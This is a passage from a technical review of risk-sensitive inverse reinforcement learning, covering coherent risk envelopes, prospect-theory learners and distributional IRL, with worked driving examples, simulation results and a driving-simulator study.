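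Skalse and Abate proved these results for general classes of models, but some of the results don't apply to risk-sensitive learners. The argument about probabilities requires a demonstrator who is indifferent between a gamble and its average, whereas a cautious driver would prefer a certain 3 to a gamble between −99 and 921 that averages 3. The argument about discounting should still apply to a demonstrator who uses a coherent risk measure on the discounted total, since adding a constant doesn't change any choice.

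Skalse and Abate also prove that if behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, two very different reward functions can produce almost identical policies, so a tiny error in estimating the policy can lead to the wrong reward function. Learning the behavioural model from the same data is not an easy solution either. They cite a 2018 theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a learner cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model from one set of demonstrations just by preferring the simplest joint explanation.

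These are all worst-case results, and a sensible learner would not consider a road that costs −99. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward remains among them. In the example, ruling out negative costs is enough. If B averages 3 at a blockage chance of 0.1, a blockage can then cost at most 30, and an error of 0.01 in the chance shifts the average by at most 0.3. The protection is much weaker for rare outcomes. If the bad outcome has a chance of one in a million, its cost can be as high as 3 million, and an error of one in a hundred thousand could shift the average by 30.

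## Theory: recovering a coherent risk measure from choices

A coherent risk measure describes a demonstrator by the probabilities they plan for, whereas a utility curve describes them by how bad they find each total cost. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) built a learner based on coherent risk measures in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. Singh and colleagues extended it and proved what it can recover.

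### The risk envelope

Suppose a decision can lead to L possible outcomes, and outcome i has cost Zᵢ. A theorem of Artzner and colleagues states that a risk measure ρ is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set P of probability distributions such that

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of (q₁Z₁ + q₂Z₂ + … + q_L Z_L).

The set P is called the risk envelope. It is convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in P is also in P. A person with a coherent risk measure acts as if an opponent will choose the probabilities from P after seeing their decision.

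Such a maximum is coherent, which is easy to check. For instance, it is subadditive because the distribution that is worst for two risks held together gives each risk an expected cost no higher than that risk's own worst distribution does. Proving the converse, that every coherent measure has this form, requires some convex geometry.

If P contains only the true distribution, ρ is the average cost and the person is risk-neutral. If P contains every distribution, ρ is the worst possible cost. CVaR at level α lies in between, and its envelope contains all distributions that give no outcome more than 1/α times its true probability. For the road with a 0.1 chance of a blockage, the envelope of CVaR at α = 0.5 includes every blockage probability from 0 to 0.2.

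*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) points out that each coherent risk measure has exactly one envelope. Two people with different envelopes must therefore assign different risks to at least one gamble, though the demonstrations may never include that gamble.

Majumdar and colleagues restrict P to polytopes, which have flat faces and finitely many corners. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so the worst case always lies at a corner. Singh and colleagues note that the model resembles Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's older theory of ambiguity aversion, which outperformed several competitors in a 2010 study of single-stage decisions.

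The method assumes that the demonstrator knows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. The learner doesn't use the true probabilities to infer the envelope either, so the envelope reflects mistaken beliefs as well as caution and need not contain the true distribution. Majumdar and Pavone recommend a further axiom for robots, law invariance, under which risk depends only on how likely each cost is and not on which event causes it. A driver who fears sudden braking more than an equally likely and equally costly tyre failure violates this axiom, but the envelope method can represent such a driver because it does not impose the axiom. However, the envelope cannot represent outcomes missing from the learner's list.

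### What one choice rules out

Suppose the learner knows the cost gⱼ(u) of taking action u if outcome j occurs, and observes the demonstrator take the action u\*. If u\* minimises the worst expected cost over P, no small change to it can make that worst case better. For an action within its physical limits, this means that some distribution v in P attains the worst case at u\* and also satisfies

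v₁g₁′(u\*) + v₂g₂′(u\*) + … + v_L g_L′(u\*) = 0,

where the dashes denote slopes. Under v, the benefit of a slightly larger action in some outcomes exactly cancels the harm in others.

The learner doesn't know v, but it can find the highest expected cost at u\*, τ′, among all distributions that satisfy the equation. The equation and the expected cost are both linear in v, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The demonstrator's own v is among these distributions, so the demonstrator's worst expected cost at u\* is at most τ′. The envelope therefore cannot contain any distribution with an expected cost at u\* above τ′, and the learner keeps only the half-space in which v₁g₁(u\*) + … + v_L g_L(u\*) ≤ τ′.

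The learner begins with every possible distribution and makes one such cut for each demonstration. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the remaining set contains the true envelope, so it is called an outer approximation. The learner can also make tighter cuts by searching only the distributions left by earlier cuts.

### A car that may brake

Consider a driver following a car that may brake. The driver picks a gap u, with a cost of (u − 10)² if the car ahead brakes and (u − 2)² if it does not, so the ideal gap is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. A driver who minimized expected cost under a single braking probability q would choose u = 2 + 8q.

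Suppose the driver picks 5.2. The cost is then 4.8² = 23.04 if the leader brakes and 3.2² = 10.24 if not. If v is the braking probability, the slope equation is 2v(5.2 − 10) + 2(1 − v)(5.2 − 2) = 0, and its only solution is v = 0.4. This gives τ′ = 0.4 × 23.04 + 0.6 × 10.24 = 15.36. The learner removes every v for which 23.04v + 10.24(1 − v) exceeds 15.36, that is, every v above 0.4.

We can't infer the lower end of the envelope from this choice. A driver who is sure the probability is exactly 0.4 picks 5.2, and so does one who thinks it could be anything from 0 to 0.4. If the true probability is 0.1, the first driver is risk-neutral but overestimates the probability, and the second minimises CVaR at α = 0.25.

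A gap of 6 has a cost of 16 whether or not the leader brakes, so its expected cost is 16 under every distribution. The slope equation gives v = 0.5, and τ′ is also 16, so the learner removes no distributions. A driver whose envelope reaches 0.5 and one whose envelope reaches 0.9 both choose this gap.

| Observed gap | What the learner concludes about the braking probabilities in the envelope |
|---|---|
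| 2.8 | none is above 0.1 |
| 5.2 | none is above 0.4 |
| 6 | nothing |
| 7.6 | none is below 0.7 |

If the envelope contains the true probability of 0.1, even a driver who plans for the worst case never chooses a gap larger than 6, because a gap of 6 removes all uncertainty about the cost. A driver who minimises CVaR picks exactly 6 at every α of 0.2 or below, so this task reveals least about the most cautious drivers.

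The learner can find out more from other situations. If the driver is carrying something fragile, so that braking has an extra cost of 64 at any gap, the driver whose envelope stops at 0.5 still picks 6, but the one whose envelope reaches 0.9 picks 9.2. To find the lower end, the learner needs a situation in which the driver would be worse off if the leader did not brake, such as one where the driver would then miss a chance to change lanes, at an extra cost of 100. The driver now plans for the lowest braking probability in the envelope, and the learner can infer that probability from the chosen gap.

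Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which choices reveal nothing about risk aversion. If every outcome has one of two costs, and people agree on the probabilities, they all prefer the option with the smaller chance of the higher cost, whatever weighted average of CVaRs they use. So a learner that records only whether a trip ended in a crash, and treats all crashes as equally bad, cannot infer from the driver's choices how cautious the driver was.

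Each choice also rules out less when there are more outcomes. Suppose the leader may also brake gently, and that gentle braking has a cost of (u − 6)². A gap of 5.2 now fits many distributions, including a 0.8 chance of gentle braking and a 0.2 chance of no braking. From the same calculation as before, the learner can conclude only that the probability of hard braking is at most about 0.66, rather than 0.4.

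Physical limits also hide information. If other traffic limits the gap to 5 and the driver chooses 5, the driver may have wanted any larger gap, so the learner again removes nothing.

The method is also fragile, because it never restores a distribution that it has removed. Majumdar and colleagues warn that someone who switches from risk-averse to risk-neutral behaviour halfway through will still look risk-averse. The two-outcome example shows the opposite error. A driver who usually picks 5.2 but once picks 2.8 through inattention gets a cap of 0.1, which later choices cannot raise. The outer approximation then no longer contains the true envelope, and a cautious driver looks almost risk-neutral. The tighter version of the algorithm would at least reveal the problem, because its linear program would have no solution the next time the driver picked 5.2. The algorithm would already have removed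 the only v that explains that choice.

### What more data guarantees

Singh and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, the learner's remaining set leads to exactly the same actions as the true envelope. The theorem covers a single decision with a known cost function, and it has four main conditions:

- The demonstrator always acts optimally.
- The cost of each outcome is strictly convex in the action, meaning that it curves upward everywhere, and changes continuously with the state.
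- Actions of low cost stay within a bounded range.
- The demonstrations are dense in some region of states, so that every state in the region has demonstrations arbitrarily close to it.

The proof shows that the learner reproduces each demonstration as soon as it has processed it. With the tighter search, the distribution v that the linear program finds always remains in the learner's set after the cut. The action u\* is the best reply to v, and v is the worst remaining distribution for u\*. Neither the driver nor the imagined opponent could do better by changing, so u\* is also the best action for the learner's remaining set. Strict convexity makes this best action unique. Continuity extends the match to nearby states, and because the demonstrations are dense, every state in the region is near a demonstrated one.

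The theorem guarantees that the learner will predict the right actions in that region, but not that it will recover the right envelope. Suppose the learner sees only ordinary following, and the driver always picks 6. The remaining set then always contains every probability from 0 to 1, even though the learner's predictions are perfect. If the driver later carries something fragile, the learner predicts a gap of 10, but a driver whose envelope stops at 0.5 would still choose 6. Cheng and colleagues describe the theorem as establishing identifiability in the one-period case, which is more than it proves. They consider the broader question of whether behaviour can identify a coherent risk measure largely unresolved.

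Convexity is also a hard condition to meet. The cost of a collision jumps at contact, so it is not convex in the driver's action. Singh and colleagues leave non-convex costs as an open problem, though their outer approximation remains valid for such costs.

When data are scarce, an outer approximation makes the demonstrator look more cautious than they are. That error may be sensible for a robot that will drive on the person's behalf, but it is less safe for a robot that has to predict the person's behavior, since it may predict that a human driver will leave a gap when the driver won't.

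A learner could choose differently among the risk measures that fit. Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, starts from a reference, such as the mean or CVaR, and looks for the closest risk function that makes the observed decisions optimal. The distance between two functions is their largest difference over all possible losses. The search covers all convex risk functions, a larger class than the coherent ones because it allows risk to more than double when the stakes double. The method can also use answers to direct questions about which of two losses the person prefers, and Li argues that the result can approach the true risk function as these answers accumulate.

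For the driver who always picks 6, a learner that starts from risk neutrality would raise the highest braking probability only to 0.5, the lowest value that explains the choice. Half-space pruning would leave it at 1. The driver's behaviour supports both values equally, so the difference comes entirely from the learner's default.

### When the cost weights are unknown

So far the learner has been given every cost. In practice it is often given only the features that matter, such as distance or jerky acceleration, and has to infer their weights. Majumdar and colleagues write the cost as c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + c_Hφ_H, where each φ is a feature and each weight c is at least 0. They scale the weights to add up to 1, which doesn't change any choice because the risk measure is positively homogeneous.

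The slope equation now contains products of unknowns, vⱼ × c_h, which a linear program cannot handle. Treating each product as a single variable, zⱼₕ, makes the equation linear. These variables lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The learner makes its cuts in the space of these variables and can predict actions from the remaining set without working out the probabilities and weights.

Separating the two is useful if, for example, the same person will later face a task with different costs. Singh and colleagues do this by arranging the product variables in a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each feature. Each row sums to the probability of its outcome, and each column to the weight of its feature. If the table comes from one set of probabilities and one set of weights, all its rows are multiples of each other, a property called rank one. The average of two rank-one tables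 is usually not rank one, so requiring this property would make the problem non-convex, and the linear program does not enforce it.

For example, take a driver who gives the leader braking a probability of 0.4 and weighs two features equally. The correct table has a first row of 0.2 and 0.2 and a second row of 0.3 and 0.3. A table with rows of 0.4 and 0, then 0.1 and 0.5, has the same row and column sums, so it gives the same probabilities and weights. But it describes someone who cares only about the first feature when the leader brakes and mostly about the second when it doesn't. No driver in the model has such preferences, and the two tables can lead to different predictions.

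Singh and colleagues suggest that the learner check whether the weights read off at each corner of the remaining set agree, and whether each corner is close to rank one. Good results on both checks are encouraging but not conclusive.

In some cases, the learner can't identify the driver's risk measure however much data it has. In the braking example, suppose the learner doesn't know how heavily the driver weighs the cost when the leader brakes against the cost when it doesn't. A risk-neutral driver who knows that the braking probability is 0.1, but gives the braking cost six times the weight of the other, picks a gap of (0.1 × 6 × 10 + 0.9 × 2)/(0.1 × 6 + 0.9) = 5.2. A driver with equal weights and a cap of 0.4 picks the same gap. Each feature here matters under only one outcome, so probability and weight always appear as a product. To tell them apart, the learner needs features that matter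 under several outcomes, or choices that the driver makes after the uncertainty is resolved.

### Preparing and reacting

Driving provides choices of the latter kind. In the multi-step model of Majumdar and colleagues, the leading car picks a new manoeuvre at regular intervals and holds it until the next change. The follower's plan covers one change and has two phases. In the "prepare" phase, the follower doesn't know the leader's next manoeuvre and needs one course of action for all possibilities. In the "react" phase, the follower knows the manoeuvre and can respond. The follower minimises the cost of preparing plus the risk, ρ, of the cost of reacting. A cautious driver might drop back just before each change and close the gap afterwards.

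To make a cut, the learner needs the follower's cost under every manoeuvre, but it only sees the reaction to the one that occurred. Majumdar and colleagues exploit the fact that no uncertainty remains once the leader has chosen, so the risk attitude has no effect on the reaction. Their learner therefore proceeds in this order:

1. Infer the cost weights from the react phases, using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.
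2. Use those weights to calculate how the follower would have reacted to each manoeuvre that did not occur.
3. Solve the linear program for the whole sequence and make the cut.

The reactions play the same part here as choices between certain costs did for the driver who hated blockages.

In the model, the follower looks only one change ahead and knows when it will come. Majumdar and colleagues expect that cautious drivers who did not know the timing might keep a large, constant gap instead of dropping back periodically.

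Singh and colleagues let the follower plan for several changes in a row, applying the risk measure at each step rather than once to the total, so the follower's caution compounds. If the true probability of braking is 0.1 at each change, two successive brakings have a probability of 0.01. If the envelope allows a probability of 0.4 at each change, the follower may plan as if two successive brakings had a probability of 0.16. An envelope that the learner infers with one planning horizon may therefore imply quite different behaviour with another.

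The linear program also no longer works over the longer horizon. Every reaction the learner must consider now includes a plan for later changes, and that plan depends on the risk attitude the learner is trying to infer. The conditions for an optimal action therefore become nonlinear in the unknowns, which makes the problem intractable.

### Fitting the envelope by likelihood

For this reason, Singh and colleagues replace the cuts with a statistical fit. They fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance, and the learner estimates only how far to push each face inward. In the braking example, it would learn a lower and an upper limit for the braking probability. Their driving experiment used eight faces, which set a lower and an upper limit for each of four manoeuvres. These faces can represent CVaR at any level, since its envelope consists of upper limits on individual probabilities.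 A separate limit on the combined probability of two manoeuvres would require additional faces.

The learner also simplifies the driver's options by grouping the recorded driving into 15 typical trajectories for the next stage and 5 for the stage after that. It calculates the risk of each trajectory, working backwards from the last stage. It treats the driver as noisily rational, choosing each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(−β × risk), where β is the driver's reliability. It then adjusts the faces and the cost weights together to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

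This version tolerates mistakes. One gap of 2.8 among many of 5.2 shifts the estimate a little instead of permanently capping it. But, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it loses both guarantees. The fitted envelope may not contain the true one, and no theorem ensures that the predicted actions become correct as data accumulate. The likelihood can also have several peaks, and kinks where its slope is undefined, so the search may miss the best fit.

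The assumption about mistakes also lets the learner distinguish between drivers whose best actions are identical. Suppose two drivers with β = 1 both favour a gap of 6, but one has an envelope that reaches 0.5 and the other has an envelope that reaches 0.9. At a gap of 5, the worst expected cost is 17 for the first and 23.4 for the second, compared with 16 for both at a gap of 6. The first driver therefore picks 5 about 37 per cent as often as 6, while the second picks it about once for every 1,600 times they pick 6. The learner can rely on this difference only if people make mistakes in proportion to exp(−β × risk). If a driver drifts to 5 because of a distraction, the learner will wrongly treat it as evidence of a narrower envelope.

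### Choosing what the leader does

In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined why the half-space cuts sometimes converge slowly. They found that many demonstrations are redundant because they cut in a direction where earlier demonstrations have already removed everything they could. A robot is often the main source of uncertainty for the people around it, so it can influence which demonstrations it sees. For instance, a learner that controls the leading car can choose manoeuvres that reveal more about the follower's risk preferences.

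The direction of a cut depends only on the observed action's cost under each outcome, so the learner can predict the direction of a future cut without solving a linear program. For each manoeuvre it could choose, the learner works out the resulting situation and samples actions that the person might take there, uniformly because the person's behaviour is not yet known. It then compares the resulting cut directions with those of earlier cuts that removed something. A manoeuvre scores highly if its predicted directions differ from the earlier ones, and the learner picks each manoeuvre with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In the two-outcome example there are only two directions, since a cut either lowers the ceiling on the braking probability or raises the floor. After several cuts to the ceiling, the learner would favour manoeuvres that lead to a situation like the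 missed lane change, which could reveal the floor.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated demonstrator and three possible disturbances. At the seventh step, the learner gave them probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17. It drew the first, and the next demonstration cut away a part of the set that the original algorithm had not cut into after 47 steps of another run. In their simulations, active selection generally made convergence faster and less variable. Active selection is still a heuristic, because a new direction makes a useful cut more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

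The evidence from people is weaker. Chen and colleagues tested the multi-step version in a driving simulator, but did not compare drivers with and without active selection, because people tend to change their driving style between runs. Instead, they chose the leader's manoeuvres at random and checked afterwards whether their method would have favoured the informative ones. At the stage that most shaped one risk-seeking driver's envelope, the method would have chosen acceleration with probability 0.42, only slightly above the 0.38 for a steady speed, and braking with probability 0.20. They add that the multi-step version depends heavily on how well the learner has inferred the cost weights, since it calculates all the unobserved reactions from them.

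Like the earlier methods, active selection assumes that the person's envelope stays fixed. Chen and colleagues concede that people adapt to the disturbances they experience. A leader that brakes more often to learn about the follower's fear of braking also gives the follower reason to think that braking is common. Because the envelope reflects beliefs as well as caution, the extra braking may change the envelope the learner is trying to measure.

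## Simulation: recovering a risk attitude that is known in advance

Researchers cannot observe a person's true risk attitude, so they can only score a learner on how well it predicts the person's further choices. In a simulation, they choose a risk attitude, program an agent to act on it, and compare the learner's estimate with the attitude they chose. They can also generate thousands of demonstrations from an attitude that never changes.

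Some tests compare the inferred risk attitude with the true one. More often, researchers compare only the learner's behaviour with the demonstrator's, which is an easier test to pass because many risk attitudes can lead to the same actions.

### Uneven reactions to surprise

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) models the demonstrator as a Q-learner, an agent that keeps an estimate, Q, of how good each action is in each state. After each step, the agent calculates its temporal-difference error, which is the reward it received, plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus its old estimate. An ordinary Q-learner shifts its estimate by a fraction of this error, so Q settles where positive and negative errors cancel on average.

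Ratliff and Mazumdar first pass the surprise y through a value function from prospect theory:

v(y) = k₊ × y^ζ₊ if y is positive, and −k₋ × (−y)^ζ₋ otherwise.

If k₋ is larger than k₊, a disappointment moves the estimate further than an equally large pleasant surprise, and Q settles below the average. For example, suppose a driver with k₊ = 1, k₋ = 2.25 and both exponents equal to 1 is learning about the road that costs 1 nine times in ten and 21 when it is blocked. If the driver expects a cost of c, a clear morning is a pleasant surprise of c − 1 and a blockage is a disappointment of 21 − c. The estimate stops drifting when 0.9 × (c − 1) = 0.1 × 2.25 × (21 − c), which gives c = 5. CVaR at α = 0.5 gives this road the same score.

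A loss in this model is anything worse than the agent expected, whereas Tversky and Kahneman measured losses from a reference point such as paying nothing. The model also has no separate distortion of probabilities, though with only two outcomes, the agent's uneven reactions to gains and losses can have the same effect.

The learner has to find the k and ζ values from the demonstrator's actions. It assumes that the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), and then repeats three steps:

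1. For the current guess at the parameters, apply the Q-learning update until Q stops changing.
2. Work out how Q would change if each parameter changed slightly. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that this derivative exists for almost all parameter values, and that the learner can find it by a similar repeated update.
3. Move the parameters in the direction that makes the observed actions more likely.

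The likelihood can have several peaks, so the algorithm starts from several random guesses and keeps the best result. The prospect-theory curve is infinitely steep at zero when an exponent is below 1, which violates the conditions of the proof. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore also use the ℓ-prospect function, a slightly smoothed version with almost the same shape but a finite slope there.

### A grid and a taxi queue

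Ratliff and Mazumdar first test their method in a grid world, a standard toy problem in which an agent moves between squares. A final square gives a reward of +1 or −1, and the squares on the way give +0.1 or −0.1. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.93 and slips in each of the seven other directions with probability 0.01. They created demonstrators with five patterns of behaviour, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and gave the learner 1,000 trajectories from each.

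The learner's score was the total variation distance between its policy and the demonstrator's, which is the share of probability that would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. Averaged over the squares, this distance was 0.015 to 0.047 for the prospect function, 0.010 to 0.013 for the smoothed version, and at most 0.0022 for a simpler exponential value function with one parameter. The learned policy always had the same most likely path as the demonstrator's. The distance shrank roughly in proportion to n^−0.54, where n is the number of trajectories, so halving it takes between three and four times as much data.

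The exponential function is the only one for which Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the learner found the demonstrator's actual value function. With the prospect function, no learner could have recovered all four parameters. If k₊ and k₋ both double, good and bad surprises still balance at the same point, so a learner can infer only their ratio from behaviour. Even this ratio can be hard to separate from the exponents. A driver with a ratio of 2.66 and exponents of 0.88 also finds the risky road as bad as a certain cost of 5, and only choices involving surprises of other sizes would distinguish that driver from the one above.

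In the second test, a passenger in Washington, D.C. repeatedly decides whether to take a ride at the current price or wait for a better one. Ratliff and Mazumdar used real data on Uber's basic fares, on surge prices recorded every three minutes for two weeks in November 2016, and on travel times for one route at 5 a.m. From these they estimated, for instance, that a normal price had an 88 per cent chance of still being normal at the next step. But they simulated the passengers, and chose the cost of waiting and the rate at which satisfaction with the ride falls over time.

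The average distance between the policies ranged from 0.006 to 0.013 for passengers with prospect value functions. That is a good result for the algorithm, but the passengers were simulated, so the test provides no evidence about how Uber's customers feel about risk. Ratliff and Mazumdar also describe the simulated passengers inconsistently, writing in one place that more risk-averse passengers are more likely to take the ride and in another that they are less likely to.

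Both tests also gave the learner the rewards, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the demonstrator's reliability β and the reference point. With real people, a learner would have to estimate or assume most of these. The journal version, Ratliff and Mazumdar's *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), omits the ride-sharing test and lists estimating the reference point as an open question.

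### Inferring random rewards

Ratliff and Mazumdar fix the rewards and infer the risk attitude, whereas Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the risk measure in advance, usually CVaR at α = 0.05, and infer the rewards. Their learner, DistIRL, treats the reward for each action as random and infers its whole distribution, including its spread and sometimes its skew. They leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

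A standard learner adjusts the reward until the demonstrator's average return is at least as high as that of the learner's own policy. DistIRL instead asks for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every threshold z, the demonstrator's return is no more likely than the learner's to be at or below z. If F_E(z) and F_π(z) are these two probabilities for the demonstrator and the learner's policy, the loss is

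∫ max(F_E(z) − F_π(z), 0) dz.

In the two-road example, the risk measure determines whether the learner can keep the true costs. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the slow road, with a return of −4, and the learner starts from the true costs. A risk-neutral policy would take the risky road. F_E would then exceed F_π by 0.9 at every threshold between −4 and −1, giving a loss of 2.7, and the learner would wrongly change the costs to reduce it. A policy that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 also takes the slow road, so the two distributions are identical, the loss is zero and the learner can keep the true costs.

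DistIRL repeatedly estimates the distribution of its policy's returns, improves the policy according to the risk measure, and adjusts the reward distribution to reduce the loss. A penalty keeps the rewards close to a prior guess. Under several assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer reduce the loss, but they do not claim the resulting reward is unique.

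In a five-by-five grid, a risk-averse demonstrator could go to a reliable goal or to one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The demonstrator chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL recovered both goals and the higher variance at the uncertain one, while a Bayesian method that matches only average returns did not recover the variance.

This success depends on the learner assuming the right risk attitude. For a normally distributed reward, the average of the worst 5 per cent of cases is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so the uncertain goal scores −1.06. If the demonstrator had used α = 0.5, a goal with the same mean would need a standard deviation of about 2.6 to score the same. A learner that assumes the wrong α can therefore fit the demonstrator's avoidance of the goal but infer the wrong variance.

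The larger tests used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a running robot, has a 0.1 probability of losing 70 points whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Hopper and Walker2d face similar penalties for leaning too far. Wu and colleagues trained the demonstrators to maximise CVaR and gave each learner ten demonstrations. The table shows the average scores.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
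| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |

DistIRL nearly matched the demonstrators, but none of its competitors was designed for risk-averse demonstrators. ValueDICE assumes risk neutrality, and Wu and colleagues expected Offline ML-IRL to do badly because it relied on a model of the environment that they had trained on data from risk-neutral rewards. An average score is also a poor measure of the worst cases, so their comparison of returns over 200 HalfCheetah runs is more relevant. In those runs, DistIRL reproduced the spread and tails of the demonstrator's returns much better than the Bayesian method did.

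Wu and colleagues also applied DistIRL to recordings of real mice. The average rewards it inferred from the mice's movements had a correlation of about 0.3 with their measured dopamine levels. This is some evidence that the inferred rewards are meaningful outside a simulation, but it does not test the assumed risk attitude.

### Copying the distribution of returns

In Lazzati and Metelli's *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, the learner knows the rewards and looks for a policy whose total return has the same distribution as the demonstrator's, without choosing a risk measure. Lazzati and Metelli measure the mismatch between the two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between their cumulative distribution curves. Earlier methods matched only the mean and the CVaR at one level.

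The two proposed algorithms are RS-BC and RS-KT. RS-BC copies how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, counting separately for each running total of reward. RS-KT, which requires the transition probabilities, estimates the distribution of the demonstrator's total reward and then solves a linear program to find the policy that best reproduces it.

In 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps, the distance after 10,000 demonstrations was 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.011 for RS-KT. Two standard imitation methods remained at 0.068, barely better than after 300 demonstrations, because they ignore the running total. When the demonstrator also ignored it, ordinary behaviour cloning did best. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC's distance was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. RS-KT was slow to run at this size, so Lazzati and Metelli checked only its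 estimate of the demonstrator's distribution, which had an error of 0.008. The final policy's error is at most twice that.

A small distance gives less assurance about rare outcomes. If the distance is ε, the CVaRs of the two policies at level α can differ by up to ε/α. A distance of 0.005 therefore limits the difference to 0.01 at α = 0.5, but only to 0.5 at α = 0.01, which is a tenth of the range of total rewards in these tests (0 to 5). The demonstrators also followed randomly generated policies, so there was no risk attitude to recover, and the simulations measured how well the algorithms copy a distribution.

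### When the learner has the wrong model

In most of these tests, the demonstrator followed the same model that the learner was fitting. A good score therefore shows that the algorithm can find the right parameters, or equivalent ones, from a certain amount of data, but not that people behave according to the model. Simulations that generate behaviour from one risk model and fit another are more informative for this reason.

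Ratliff and Mazumdar ran such a test in the grid world. Their demonstrator had a prospect value function with k₋ = 2, k₊ = 1, ζ₋ = 0.9 and ζ₊ = 0.7, which makes it cautious about gains, bold about losses and loss-averse. They fitted three value functions to 10,000 trajectories. The policies from the prospect function and its smoothed version were both within 0.015 of the demonstrator's policy on average, and the policy from the exponential function was within 0.054. The exponential curve bends the same way everywhere, so it cannot represent both caution about gains and boldness about losses. Its errors also varied much more across squares, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, against 0.013 for the others.

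Yet even the exponential function produced the correct most likely path, so a researcher who compared only the paths would have missed the error. Ratliff and Mazumdar did not test the fitted functions in a second grid, where a wrong risk attitude might have caused larger errors. In the journal version, the only "wrong" model is the smoothed function, which is nearly identical to the right one.

Wu and colleagues varied the risk measure that DistIRL assumed for HalfCheetah, while the demonstrations came from a risk-averse agent. CVaR at α = 0.05 scored 3,540, slightly above the main result. The score fell to 3,384 at α = 0.5 and 2,851 at α = 0.9, and a strongly risk-seeking measure scored only 445. A badly wrong assumption was therefore easy to detect. But raising α from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the score by only 4 per cent, about as much as it varied between repeated runs at α = 0.5. Someone who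 chose α by this score could not be confident about how cautious the demonstrator was.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, though its learners received choices between pairs of robot actions instead of demonstrations. A robot moved among simulated pedestrians, and 50 simulated runs provided the possible outcomes of each action. Some simulated users judged actions by expected utility, where utility was a weighted sum of features such as progress and collisions. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or more extreme ones. Tung and colleagues fitted both models to both kinds of user and measured regret, which is how much worse the learned model's chosen action is than the best available action, by the user's own standards.

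Each learner had lower regret than the other when the users followed the theory it assumed. With prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner kept improving with more data, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner was distorting the reward to explain the users' caution. The results for expected-utility users are a weaker test, because prospect theory includes this kind of expected utility as a special case. The prospect-theory learner could therefore represent these users correctly, but it needed more data to estimate its extra parameters. The test also leaves out most outcomes with a chance well below one in 50, because they never appear in the 50 runs.

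None of these studies fits a coherent risk measure to a demonstrator who follows prospect theory. A learner that did so using CVaR would predict some choices badly, because CVaR cannot represent the risk-seeking that Tversky and Kahneman found when a loss was likely. For example, α = 0.29 matches their median participant's caution about a 1 per cent chance of losing $400, but a learner that used this value would predict that the participant considers a 95 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $100 for certain.

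## Experiment: ten drivers following an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested their likelihood-based learner on ten people in a driving simulator. They wanted to know whether a minute of someone's driving is enough to infer a risk envelope, and whether the envelope predicts the next minute better than a risk-neutral model does.

### The driving game

Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive behind a computer-controlled car. Singh and colleagues described this car as an "erratic driver" and asked participants to follow it as closely as possible without hitting or passing it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car picked a new manoeuvre at random. With probability 0.3 each, it did nothing, accelerated or braked, and with probability 0.1 it changed lane. Participants knew the four manoeuvres, their timing, and that the lead car did not react to their driving, but they did not know the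 probabilities. They could estimate these by watching, so the task lay between known risk and ambiguity.

After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to train the model and another minute to test it. The lead car made the same sequence of manoeuvres for everyone, so differences between participants did not come from seeing different manoeuvres.

The cost function had six features: being too close to the leader, being too far behind, driving at a different speed, accelerating jerkily, being out of line with the leader and leaving the road. The model assumed that drivers planned two manoeuvres, or three seconds, ahead. The risk-neutral model used for comparison had the same features and planning horizon, but minimised average cost under the leader's true probabilities.

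Both models predicted the driver's movements over each 1.5-second segment of the test, starting from where the cars actually were. Singh and colleagues measured the error in each segment and reported the percentage by which it was smaller for the risk-sensitive model, averaged over 51 segments.

### Three styles of driving

The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leader and often slowed down before the leader had done anything. In this driver's envelope, the probability of braking ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, compared with a true value of 0.3. The probability of acceleration was low. The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap 22 per cent better than the risk-neutral model.

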